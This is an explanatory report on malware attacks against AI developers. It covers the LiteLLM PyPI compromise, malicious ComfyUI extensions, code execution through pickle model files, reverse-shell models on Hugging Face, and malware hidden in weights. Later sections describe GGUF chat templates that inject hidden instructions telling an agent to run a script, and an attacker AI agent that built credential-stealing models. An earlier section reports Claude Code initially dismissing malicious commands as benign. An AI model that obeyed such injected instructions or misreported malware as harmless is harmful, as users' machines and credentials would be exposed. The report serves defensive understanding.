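On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload two versions directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions carried the same payload but started it differently.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attackers put the malicious code in the file for the proxy, a server through which a company can send its requests to AI models, so the code ran only on machines that used the proxy. In 1.82.8 they added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python looks for .pth files whenever it starts and can execute lines in them, so the code in this version ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. Trend Micro, a security company, sees the quick change as evidence that the attackers understood Python well.

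Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the payload first collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command history, and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. It then encrypted the data so that only the attackers could read it and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

Next it installed a background service that would start again after a reboot. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) gives its name as "System Telemetry Service", which sounds like an ordinary part of Linux. The service repeatedly contacted a second server, then downloaded and ran whatever program that server offered. Besides the theft, this gave the attackers a command-and-control channel. Unlike the attacker on Deep-Live-Cam, they could send new code for as long as the service kept running.

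In the Trivy attack, the malicious scanner installed a similar service on developers' own machines. At first, the address it checked led to a Rick Astley music video, and the service did nothing because it ignored YouTube links. By March 22 the attackers had replaced the video with a script. Datadog Security Labs found that the script checked each machine's time zone and language, wiped machines that appeared to be Iranian, and installed a backdoor on others. Datadog does not report what, if anything, the attackers delivered to LiteLLM's victims.

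The LiteLLM payload could spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across groups of computers called clusters. If its script found Kubernetes and suitable credentials, it tried to start a high-privilege program on every machine in the cluster and install the background service there, so one installation could expose a company's whole cluster.

### How a crash exposed the attack

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the malware because it crashed his computer. He had not asked for the new version of LiteLLM, but Cursor, an AI code editor, ran a plug-in that depended on the package. The 77 packages downloaded at 10:58 UTC included the newest version, 1.82.8, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier.

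The attackers' .pth file started a second copy of Python to run the payload, but they had made a mistake, and that copy also read the file and started a third, and so on. At 11:09 McMahon forced the computer to restart, with about 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the investigation that followed. The malware had created the file for the background service two minutes before the restart but had not finished writing it, so the file was empty.

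McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude first blamed runaway copies of itself and said the strange encoded commands were not malware. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude found the malicious file. At 11:58 a fresh download from PyPI, opened in isolation, still contained the file. McMahon wrote to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers, and FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02.

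The attackers apparently tried to suppress the news. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion on GitHub and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Many of the same accounts had flooded an earlier discussion about Trivy.

The crash was lucky for other users. If the attackers had corrected the mistake in version 1.82.8, McMahon's computer would have kept working, and he would have had no reason to look for the hidden service on it. Version 1.82.7 did not have the mistake because it did not include the .pth file.

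### How long were the releases available?

Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking the versions at 11:25 UTC. PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes, and Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which repeats an account by Snyk, gives about three hours.

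The two short figures are wrong, because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded the malware from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figure is the best supported. PyPI says the first report came one hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the time of McMahon's email. By the same calculation, PyPI blocked the package at about 13:11. Snyk's time of roughly 13:38 is close to that and may refer to a later step.

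This is also why FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in its 46-minute window, while PyPI found more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither number is a count of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never used the proxy.

### A malicious extension for ComfyUI

ComfyUI users can add features by installing custom nodes, which are extensions that other people write in Python. Snyk's *Don't Get Too Comfortable* explains that ComfyUI automatically loads the code in its extensions folder when it starts. Someone who installs an extension therefore trusts its author about as much as they trust ComfyUI's developers.

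In 2024 an extension called ComfyUI_LLMVISION offered to connect ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. SentinelLABS's *NullBulge* reports that the extension's requirements.txt file pointed to altered copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming libraries. Users would expect to see both names in that file. The altered copies collected passwords saved in Chrome and Firefox, along with details of the computer, and posted them to a Discord channel.

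By June 9, the extension's page displayed "COMPROMISED BY NULLBULGE GROUP", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. NullBulge presented itself as activists defending artists against AI, and claimed to have taken over the account of the extension's real developer. SentinelLABS doubted the takeover claim because the repository had never held harmless code.

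The later criminal case supports that doubt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025), Ryan Kramer of California admitted posting a supposed AI art program that contained a malicious file, and pretending to belong to a Russian activist group, NullBulge. The press release does not name the program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies it as the ComfyUI extension. The extension was therefore probably malicious from the beginning, which makes this case closer to trickery than to the attack on LiteLLM. The genuine product was ComfyUI, which ran the extension with all of the user's permissions.

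One victim worked for Disney. Kramer used that person's home computer to get into an online account that stored passwords, including work passwords, and used those to copy about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Disney's internal Slack channels. Kramer admitted breaking into the computers of at least two other people. A court sentenced Kramer to 15 months in prison in 2026, MyNewsLA reported.

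It is unclear whether the extension allowed remote control. Prosecutors said the file gave Kramer access to victims' computers. The code SentinelLABS recovered from the extension collects data and sends it out, but the same attacker used remote access trojans elsewhere.

ComfyUI (2025) lists the extension among its past security incidents, and began planning automatic scans of extensions because of it. In January 2025 its developers asked users whether to restrict dependencies that come directly from source repositories. The attacker on Deep-Live-Cam used such a dependency twenty months later. ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* describes malicious extensions from October 2025 that the scans flagged within days, though users had downloaded them 790 times before the ban.

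### When does a package's code run?

A malicious Python package can harm someone who has never opened it, depending on where the attacker put the code.

| When the code runs | What sets it off | Example | Is someone who never opens the program at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Pip runs the package's setup script | The false Requests package in Deep-Live-Cam | Yes, immediately |
| Start of Python | Any Python program starts in the same environment | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Yes, usually soon |
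| Import | A program loads the package | torchtriton | Only if another program loads it |
| First use | A program uses the part that contains the code | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | No, unless another program uses that part |

A payload in a .pth file runs slightly later than one in a setup script, but the delay is often too short to help the user. Pip has already started by the time it copies the file into place, so the payload has to wait for the next Python process. FutureSearch argues instead that version 1.82.8 ran during installation, because pip is itself a Python program. On a developer's machine, the next Python process may start within seconds, since editors and other tools run Python in the background. McMahon's computer had problems within minutes, though McMahon had not deliberately started anything that used LiteLLM.

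If a package attacks on import, someone who installed it but never opened the program that uses it may have escaped. Opening the program can trigger the attack, even if the user does nothing else. A face-swapping program imports many of its packages as it starts, before the user has chosen a picture. A ComfyUI extension does the same when ComfyUI starts, even if the user has never used the extension in a project.

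Malicious code that runs only on first use has the narrowest trigger. A programmer who used version 1.82.7 to send requests to a model, but never ran the proxy, did not trigger the payload. PyPI wrote that the malware ran on installation, and OSV wrote that it ran when a program imported any part of the package. Neither of these short descriptions is accurate for both versions. Datadog Security Labs distinguishes between the versions, but still advises owners not to consider a machine safe unless they can prove that the code never ran.

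### Why the public source code can be clean

Pip normally installs a file from PyPI that somebody has built from the readable code on GitHub and uploaded separately. PyPI checks whether the uploader has permission to publish, but not whether the file matches the code on GitHub.

The LiteLLM attackers needed only permission to publish. People who installed LiteLLM directly from GitHub were safe, because the attackers never put malicious code into the project's main branch and GitHub had no release numbered 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Anyone who read the source that morning would have found nothing wrong. The same thing happened in October 2026, when version 1.107.0 contained three malicious files that were absent from the matching source code, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026).

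A published package can also differ from its source code if an attacker tampers with the build. In the Ultralytics case, the source was clean, but the attacker inserted malicious code while the project's own system was building the package.

A provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and build process produced a file, can help tell these cases apart. Ultralytics had these records for its first two malicious versions, and PyPI's investigators used them to establish that the files had come from the genuine build process. The attacker had therefore tampered with either the source or the build. The last two versions had no records, which pointed to a stolen token. A missing record is a useful warning, but a package with a valid record can still be malicious.

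The source code itself can also contain malicious code. Deep-Live-Cam's malicious entry was in its public repository. Trivy's attackers changed the code that its version tags pointed to, so someone who had read a version in February could have received different code under the same version number in March.

### Do attackers single out AI tools?

AI developers' computers attract thieves partly because many hold keys to cloud accounts and paid AI models, which an attacker can sell or use at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS found that NullBulge had sold stolen OpenAI keys. LiteLLM was an especially promising target because it passes requests to many providers, so a machine running it is likely to hold keys for more than one.

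Powerful graphics processors may also attract attackers because they can mine some cryptocurrencies, though the Ultralytics case offers little evidence of this. The user who complained had noticed the main processor at full load, not the graphics card, and ComfyUI's developers thought the attacker was targeting servers in general.

The third explanation is haste, since AI tools change quickly and people want the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM's installations automatically took the latest version. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent would have accepted the malicious versions. Neither source gives comparable figures for packages outside AI, so these figures cannot show that AI developers are more careless than others. Many of the installations were also probably made by automated builds rather than by people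 in a hurry.

The attackers' other targets suggest that AI was not their main interest. Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, TeamPCP released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on npm. It stole publishing tokens, looked up which packages each token could publish, and published infected versions of them. Datadog Security Labs counted 28 infected packages from one publisher, many with names related to insurance claims and billing, and 16 from OpenGov. On March 23 the group compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx. On March 27 it published two malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, with a payload that used the same encryption key as the LiteLLM payload. They stayed on PyPI for three hours and 42 minutes, longer than the malicious LiteLLM versions.

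NullBulge also looked beyond AI. The same attacker spread malware through modifications for BeamNG, a driving game, and used it to install ransomware.

TeamPCP seems to have chosen targets based on the credentials it had stolen. It could publish as LiteLLM because LiteLLM ran Trivy, and it could have done the same to a non-AI app with the same build process. Xygeni reports that TeamPCP set up the servers for the LiteLLM attack only the day before, which is consistent with picking a target from newly stolen credentials. LiteLLM was a very good target because it was popular and had access to valuable keys, but the same was true of Trivy, which isn't an AI tool. The stolen credentials may also be useful to other criminals. Akamai, an internet security company, reports that a ransomware group called Vect has since announced a partnership with TeamPCP.

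## Can a model file run code when it is loaded?

A model file can run code when it is loaded if its format can hold instructions as well as numbers. The most common such format is pickle, which many AI developers still use to share models. Loading a malicious pickle file runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions, as if the user had started a program. A file in the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels, so loading it does not run code. But models usually come with other files, and attackers have used those too.

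### How pickle rebuilds a model

A model in a computer's memory consists of large tables of numbers, with names and settings. To save the model, Python converts all this into a sequence of bytes, and to load it, Python reverses the process. Pickle saves the model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of Python that carries out these instructions as a small virtual machine. This machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results in a pile called a stack.

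For one table of numbers, the instructions might be:

1. Find the function "build table" in a machine-learning library and put it on the stack.
2. Put the function's inputs on the stack, here the size of the table and its numbers.
3. Call the function with those inputs and put the result in their place.
4. Stop, and give the program whatever is on top of the stack.

The function call makes pickle dangerous. Some objects can't be rebuilt from plain values alone, so pickle lets a programmer choose a function for Python to call during loading. The file contains only the function's name and inputs, and the function doesn't have to be related to models. If someone replaces "build table" with Python's ordinary "print" function and the inputs with the word "hello", loading the file will display "hello" on the screen. An attacker would instead choose a function that passes a command to the operating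 system.

The code runs even if the model is unusable. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, made a pickle file that created a text file when loaded, then damaged the pickle by inserting one byte just before the end. Python reported an error when it reached the damage, but it had already created the text file. Someone whose model fails to load may therefore wrongly assume that no code ran.

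Many users never see the word "pickle". PyTorch models usually have names ending in .pt, .pth or .bin, and Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, explain that these files are typically ZIP archives with a pickle file inside. (The .pth file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was something else, a Python startup file that happens to have the same ending.)

### Safetensors and restricted loading

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file begins with a list of its tables, with their names and sizes, and the rest is numbers. The program loading the file copies the numbers into memory and does not need to call any function named in the file.

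Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors version, but users downloaded repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has read pickle files by default in a "weights-only" mode, which permits a short list of functions and refuses all others. This blocks ordinary malicious pickles, but it also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 15.4 percent contained at least one model that needed a function outside the list. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, turned the protection off so that their models would load. Users of programs that do this may be unprotected even with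 the newest version of PyTorch.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, tries to solve this by using each library's source code to work out a separate list of allowed functions. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do harm by combining allowed functions, though this is much harder than calling any function at will.

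### Formats in face-swapping and voice-cloning programs

| Format | What it holds | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including most PyTorch files | Building instructions and numbers | Yes, unless the program restricts which functions it may call |
| Keras (.h5, .keras) | A description of the layers, and numbers | Yes, if a "Lambda layer" contains Python code and the program loads the whole model |
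| TensorFlow SavedModel | A set of calculations, and numbers | Some operations can read or write files once the model runs, but they cannot directly run system commands |
| ONNX | Calculations from a fixed set, and numbers | No attack on record |
| GGUF, for language models on home computers | Numbers, settings and usually a chat template | Not normally, but the template can cause harm later |
| Safetensors | Numbers and labels | No |

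Zhao and colleagues class the ONNX format as safe from code injection, while Kellas and colleagues write that some of its operations could be open to abuse in particular settings. Neither group knew of a real attack.

Face-swapping programs use both safer and riskier formats. In Deep-Live-Cam, inswapper and InsightFace's face-analysis models are ONNX files, the safer format, while GFPGAN is a pickle file, the riskier one. Nobody has reported malicious code in the original GFPGAN file, but a copy that a stranger uploaded to a model hub could contain it.

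Voice-cloning tools also vary in the file formats they use. Users of Retrieval-based Voice Conversion, a popular program that makes one voice sound like another, commonly exchange voices as PyTorch .pth files. The developers of F5-TTS, which imitates a voice from a short recording, have published its model in safetensors. Exchanging .pth files is riskier because they can hold code and many come from hobbyists whom the user has no way to check.

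### Python code that comes with a model

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code needed to use them. For a well-known type of model, the program that loads the file already has that code. The developer of a new type often has to supply Python files along with the weights, as DeepSeek did with its R1 language model.

According to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Hugging Face's transformers library, which many programs use to load models, downloads and runs these files only if the user or programmer switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". An attacker can copy a good model, add malicious code and present the result as an improved version, or take over a trusted account and change the files there.

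The researchers collected about 45,000 repositories with custom code from five model-sharing platforms. Most custom code has a legitimate purpose, and many models won't load without it, so the option to run it is hard to refuse. A user who has turned the option on a dozen times without trouble will probably do so again. Choosing safetensors doesn't prevent the code from running, because it can run before the program reads any weights. Unless the user requests a fixed version, the program may also run code that the owner changed after the user read it.

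Loading a dataset could also run code, with less warning than loading a model. In 2024, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets still by default ran any script that came with a dataset, though the company planned to require permission first. Zhao and colleagues examined 6,578 such scripts and found nine malicious ones, one of which stole passwords from Chrome. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into the company's own systems in which a malicious dataset ran code.

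### Models that open a reverse shell

The best-known early case is a model called goober2, which the software-security company JFrog described in 2024 in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Loading the model ran code in its pickle file that opened a reverse shell to an outside server, with separate versions for Windows and other systems.

goober2's author was probably not a criminal. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a later model with almost the same code came with a warning not to download it. JFrog objected that a harmless demonstration doesn't need to connect to a real server, and it set up a decoy computer with false secrets to see what the operator would do. The decoy connected, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. JFrog also saw user complaints about another model from the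 same series and took them as a sign of real victims.

ReversingLabs found two more reverse-shell models and reported them to Hugging Face on January 20, 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) notes that the code adapted to Windows, Linux or macOS. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model, and the company removed both within 24 hours. The models did not imitate any popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of how they were packed. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method, and few people are likely to have been harmed by them.

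In March 2026, somebody uploaded a fake copy of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Hugging Face. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the copy's settings file described a 24-layer model, whose weights should take up about 300 megabytes. The model file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained only a pickle that opened a reverse shell. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days before Hugging Face removed it.

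The reverse shell would have worked only if the attacker's server was listening, and the advisory doesn't identify anyone who loaded the file. PyTorch's weights-only mode should also have blocked the file, because the function it called is not on the permitted list. That would leave only people using older versions of PyTorch, or programs that turn the protection off, at risk. The uploader had named the account "LQCTestingSpace" and replaced the files repeatedly over two days, so this may have been another test, although the server was live.

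Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes a case that looks much less like an experiment. Several small pickle files on Hugging Face, two of them only 495 bytes long, downloaded further code onto Linux machines. The final program was a beacon for VShell, a remote-control system that lets an operator run commands and transfer files. The attacker hid the controller behind a Cloudflare service, so the program did not contact the attacker's server directly. Hugging Face was already showing a warning next to the files when Rapid7 looked. Rapid7 doesn't say whether anyone had loaded them.

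### The false OpenAI Privacy Filter

Some attackers ask the user to run a script instead of hiding code in the model file. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's instructions differed in one important way, telling users to download the whole repository and run start.bat or loader.py.

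The script first printed fake training results so that it appeared to be preparing a model. A function whose name suggested a routine file check then read a command from a dead drop on a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads. One program in the chain requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's built-in antivirus to ignore the payload, and started the payload under a name resembling Microsoft Edge's updater. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a message.

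The payload was an infostealer that took browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, and cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and captured an image of every screen. It checked for signs that it was running on a researcher's test machine and, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported, tried to disable two Windows features that help security software notice malicious behavior. HiddenLayer did not find that it gave the attacker interactive control, and the temporary task that started it did not survive a restart. However, the same download server had earlier supplied another program that contacted a known controller for WinOS 4.0, a remote-control tool. HiddenLayer considers it possible that the two campaigns are linked.

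The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer is almost certain that somebody inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. So we can't tell from the download count how many people ran the script. The high ranking may well have misled some of them, since a person choosing between two similar repositories would tend to trust the one at the top of the list. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on April 24, with nearly the same script and the same dead drop.

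### The AI agent that stole its own keys

On November 24, 2026, a new account published a fake version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's investigation. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, and it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

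The code could start in three ways. The repository's settings pointed the transformers library to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had switched on "trust_remote_code". Two pickle files contained the same code. The chat template, a small program that formats conversations for a language model, was written to escape the restricted environment in which transformers runs such templates. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch's weights-only mode would block the pickles and transformers would block the template. Some model servers do not restrict templates in this way and would have been at risk.

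The code searched the settings of running programs for passwords and access keys, and also looked for credentials used by Kubernetes. It saved what it stole as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the code, and did not open a command-and-control channel. To somebody monitoring the network, this would look like routine traffic between a machine-learning server and Hugging Face.

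Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new account name, with only the Python files and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from any outside victim.

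### The trojan behind the weights

Three days later, a project called Malspark published a scan of Hugging Face that had found five malicious GGUF models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes them in some detail. Antipov names the researcher as Düzgün.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models and advertised them as "uncensored". Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program at the end, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models stops reading where the weights end, so the model worked normally and the program did nothing unless somebody started it.

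On November 26, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the model began every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Antipov stresses that chatting with the model was not enough to infect the computer.

The program was a remote access trojan. It survived restarts, contacted its operator through the anonymity network Tor, stole saved passwords, recorded keystrokes, and could take screenshots and webcam pictures. It also mined the cryptocurrency Monero while the computer was idle.

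The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no Windows program. When a user message included a common phrase such as "What is", their templates inserted a false system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. If the model was controlling an AI agent with command-line access, the attack could work without a person copying anything. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its effects are unknown. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 recommends turning off any setting that lets an agent run commands without asking.

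Pillar Security (2025) had warned of this weakness in July 2025. It showed that a GGUF template could contain hidden instructions that took effect only for certain questions, and that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while users downloaded a different one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that they did not consider this a flaw in their platforms, leaving users to check models themselves.

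A trigger phrase in a template does not come from training, though it can look like a model backdoor. A user can remove it by replacing the template, without changing the weights. Choosing safetensors does not remove the risk, because those models also come with chat settings, usually in a separate file.

Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27 and 2,807 times before the last of them disappeared from Hugging Face. The number of infections was probably far below even the smaller figure, because Mir2k's models had the malicious command in their templates only from November 26. Someone who downloaded one earlier and never updated it had the trojan on the disk but nothing to start it. However, a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another source of models for home use, when Faisal wrote.

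### Which cases gave remote control?

| Case | What started the code | Remote control? | Known use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| goober2 and related models, 2024 | Loading a pickle | Yes, a reverse shell | User complaints; JFrog's decoy received no commands |
| Two models found by ReversingLabs, 2025 | Loading a pickle, but not with PyTorch's standard function | Yes, a reverse shell | None reported |
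| VShell files found by Rapid7 | Loading a pickle | Yes, a remote-control program | None reported |
| False Qwen2, March 2026 | Loading a pickle | Yes, a reverse shell | None reported |
| False Privacy Filter, May 2026 | The user ran a script | Not documented; a loader and an infostealer | Number unknown |
| The AI agent's models, November 2026 | Mainly custom Python code | No, one-way theft | Only the agent's own machine |
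| Mir2k's models, November 2026 | The user ran a command from the model's answer | Yes, a remote access trojan | Number unknown |
| timdedid's models, November 2026 | An AI agent followed a hidden instruction | Unknown | Number unknown |

In every pickle case where the loader accepted the file, loading it was enough to run the code. The false Privacy Filter and Mir2k's models, which seem to have been aimed at ordinary users' money, relied instead on persuading users to follow instructions. The attackers may have chosen this method because PyTorch restricts loading, or only because a believable instruction works on many people and takes less skill.

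Criminals have also used Hugging Face without a working model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who stored malware and stolen data there for a malicious npm package. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* reports a similar use for phone malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026 attackers created 3,501 pages in the part of Hugging Face meant for demonstrations. The pages led Roblox players to a site that told them to paste a command, which installed an infostealer.

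### How common are malicious models?

Researchers have counted malicious models several times, with very different results. JFrog's 2024 survey scanned new uploads several times a day and found about 100 models with what it called real, harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary of that survey, says that about 20 percent opened a reverse shell and 95 percent were PyTorch models. JFrog excluded false alarms from its count, but the same article says that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers and people seeking rewards for finding flaws. The article does not give the number of models scanned, so no rate can be calculated from it.

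Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Their system, MalHug, analyzed models without running them. It translated pickle instructions into readable code, then traced data through that code to detect, for example, whether it collected a password and passed it to a function that sends data over the network. The researchers reviewed the results by hand. Searching only for risky functions would have been of little use, because one function accounted for 3,775 of the hits in model files and none of those was an attack.

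*Models Are Codes* reports 91 malicious models among 705,991, of which 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras. The paper's abstract on the conference's website gives 264 instead and doesn't explain the difference. The figure of 91 is the better one to use because the paper breaks it down by format.

Malspark's count of five came from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. *Canary*, a separate audit of GGUF files, found 24 templates that manipulated a model's answers without running any code. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, made the broadest count. It found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, according to The Next Web (2026).

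| Survey | What it counted | Found | Examined | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious code in pickle and Keras models | 91 | 705,991 models | 12.9 |
| The same, conference abstract | Not explained | 264 | More than 705,000 models | About 37 |
| Malspark, November 2026 | Hidden programs and malicious templates | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories | 0.15 |
| Malspark, GGUF repositories only | The same | 5 | 226,310 repositories | 2.2 |
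| *Canary* | Templates that manipulate answers | 24 | About 185,000 GGUF models | About 13 |
| Protect AI | Anything unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 | More than 4 million models | Just under 1,300 |

The table does not show that malicious models became 84 times rarer between 2024 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues searched for code in pickle and Keras files, while everything Malspark found was in GGUF files. The 2024 figure also seems to include some harmless demonstrations, since one of the researchers' categories for their finds was "proof-of-concept".

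The two surveys also covered different periods. MalHug monitored the hub for three months and found models published over more than two years, while Malspark recorded what was online on one day. The AI agent's 13 repositories had gone offline two days before that, and the fake Qwen2 and fake Privacy Filter had gone months earlier, so Malspark's total could not include any of them. Hugging Face also grew more than fourfold between the two surveys. If the number of malicious uploads had doubled, the rate would still have fallen by more than half.

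The rate also depends on which repositories are counted. About 133,000 of the repositories that Zhao and colleagues examined contained no model, and excluding them raises the rate from 12.9 to 15.9 per 100,000.

Comparing periods within a single survey is more reliable, because the method stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of malicious uploads generally rose and was highest in the first half of 2024. Kellas and colleagues cite another study that found a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads in a year. These results suggest growth up to that time, although Hugging Face has had longer to remove older malicious models, which would make recent ones look more common by comparison.

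None of these surveys sorts models by purpose, so they cannot show whether face-swapping or voice-cloning models are more dangerous than others. The rates also do not measure a user's risk, because that depends on which models people download. The fake Privacy Filter was only one repository among millions, but it spent part of a day at the top of the list.

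## Can the weights alone give an attacker control?

Weights alone cannot give an attacker control, because they are numbers and cannot connect a computer to an attacker. They can carry malware as hidden data, and whoever trains a model can make it respond to a secret trigger, but the attacker gains control only if other software acts on the data or the response. An ordinary face-swapping program doesn't do this, but an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands, might.

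People use "backdoor" to mean hidden malware, a model's trained response to a trigger, or remote access. Of these, only remote access lets an attacker operate the machine.

### Malware hidden in the numbers

A weight commonly takes up four bytes. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) observed that the first byte largely determines the number's size. An attacker can therefore replace the other three bytes with pieces of a program, and the weight will still look plausible. The researchers tested this on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that they had trained to recognize clothing. They overwrote about three-quarters of the neurons in one layer with malware and retrained the other layers. The 178-megabyte model then contained 36.9 megabytes of malware and had lost no more than one percent of its accuracy. They submitted some of their altered models to 58 antivirus engines, and none of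 the engines flagged them.

Small models have less room for a hidden program. MobileNet, a 13.55-megabyte network for phones, recognized 71.9 percent of test pictures. After researchers hid a 7.1-megabyte program in it, it recognized 0.1 percent.

Further training corrupts malware hidden this way because it changes the weights. *MaleficNet* (2022) addressed this with two techniques from radio communication. It spread each bit of the malware faintly over many weights, and it added error-correcting codes, which can restore a message after part of it has changed. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) tested an extended version with 12 real pieces of malware. The largest, at 1.88 megabytes, reduced the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 73.37 to 71.72 percent. Only 0.08 megabytes of malware reduced the accuracy of DenseNet, which has about a twentieth as many weights,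 from 62.13 to 52.36 percent. None of 32 antivirus engines found the malware, and it survived further training.

Software that uses a model only calculates with its weights, so malware hidden in them does nothing until other code collects the pieces, reassembles the program and starts it. Wang and colleagues assumed that a "receiver" program was already running on the victim's computer. Hitaj and colleagues put the extraction code in the pickle part of a PyTorch file, so it ran when someone loaded the model. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since January 2025, blocks such code from running.

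Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI's Neurons and It Worked Scarily Well* quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who objects that a computer with software that can extract the malware may already be under the attacker's control, which leaves less reason to hide anything. This is a good argument against using weights for a first infection. But an attacker who already has a loader on the machine could use a model update to deliver new code, much as the Deep-Live-Cam attacker used a Telegraph page. To anyone watching the network, the update would look like a program downloading a model.

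Criminals seem to have had little need for such methods so far. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) says that real attacks have typically kept the malicious code separate from the weights. The trojan in Mir2k's models was also separate, coming after the weights in the file.

### Removing hidden malware by shuffling

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably detect malware in weights. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) says that no public method could. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites earlier detectors that recognized some hidden payloads, including MaleficNet's, but needed complicated training. *MEASER* (2025) describes a newer way of hiding malware in language models, which one existing detector missed even at the smallest setting.

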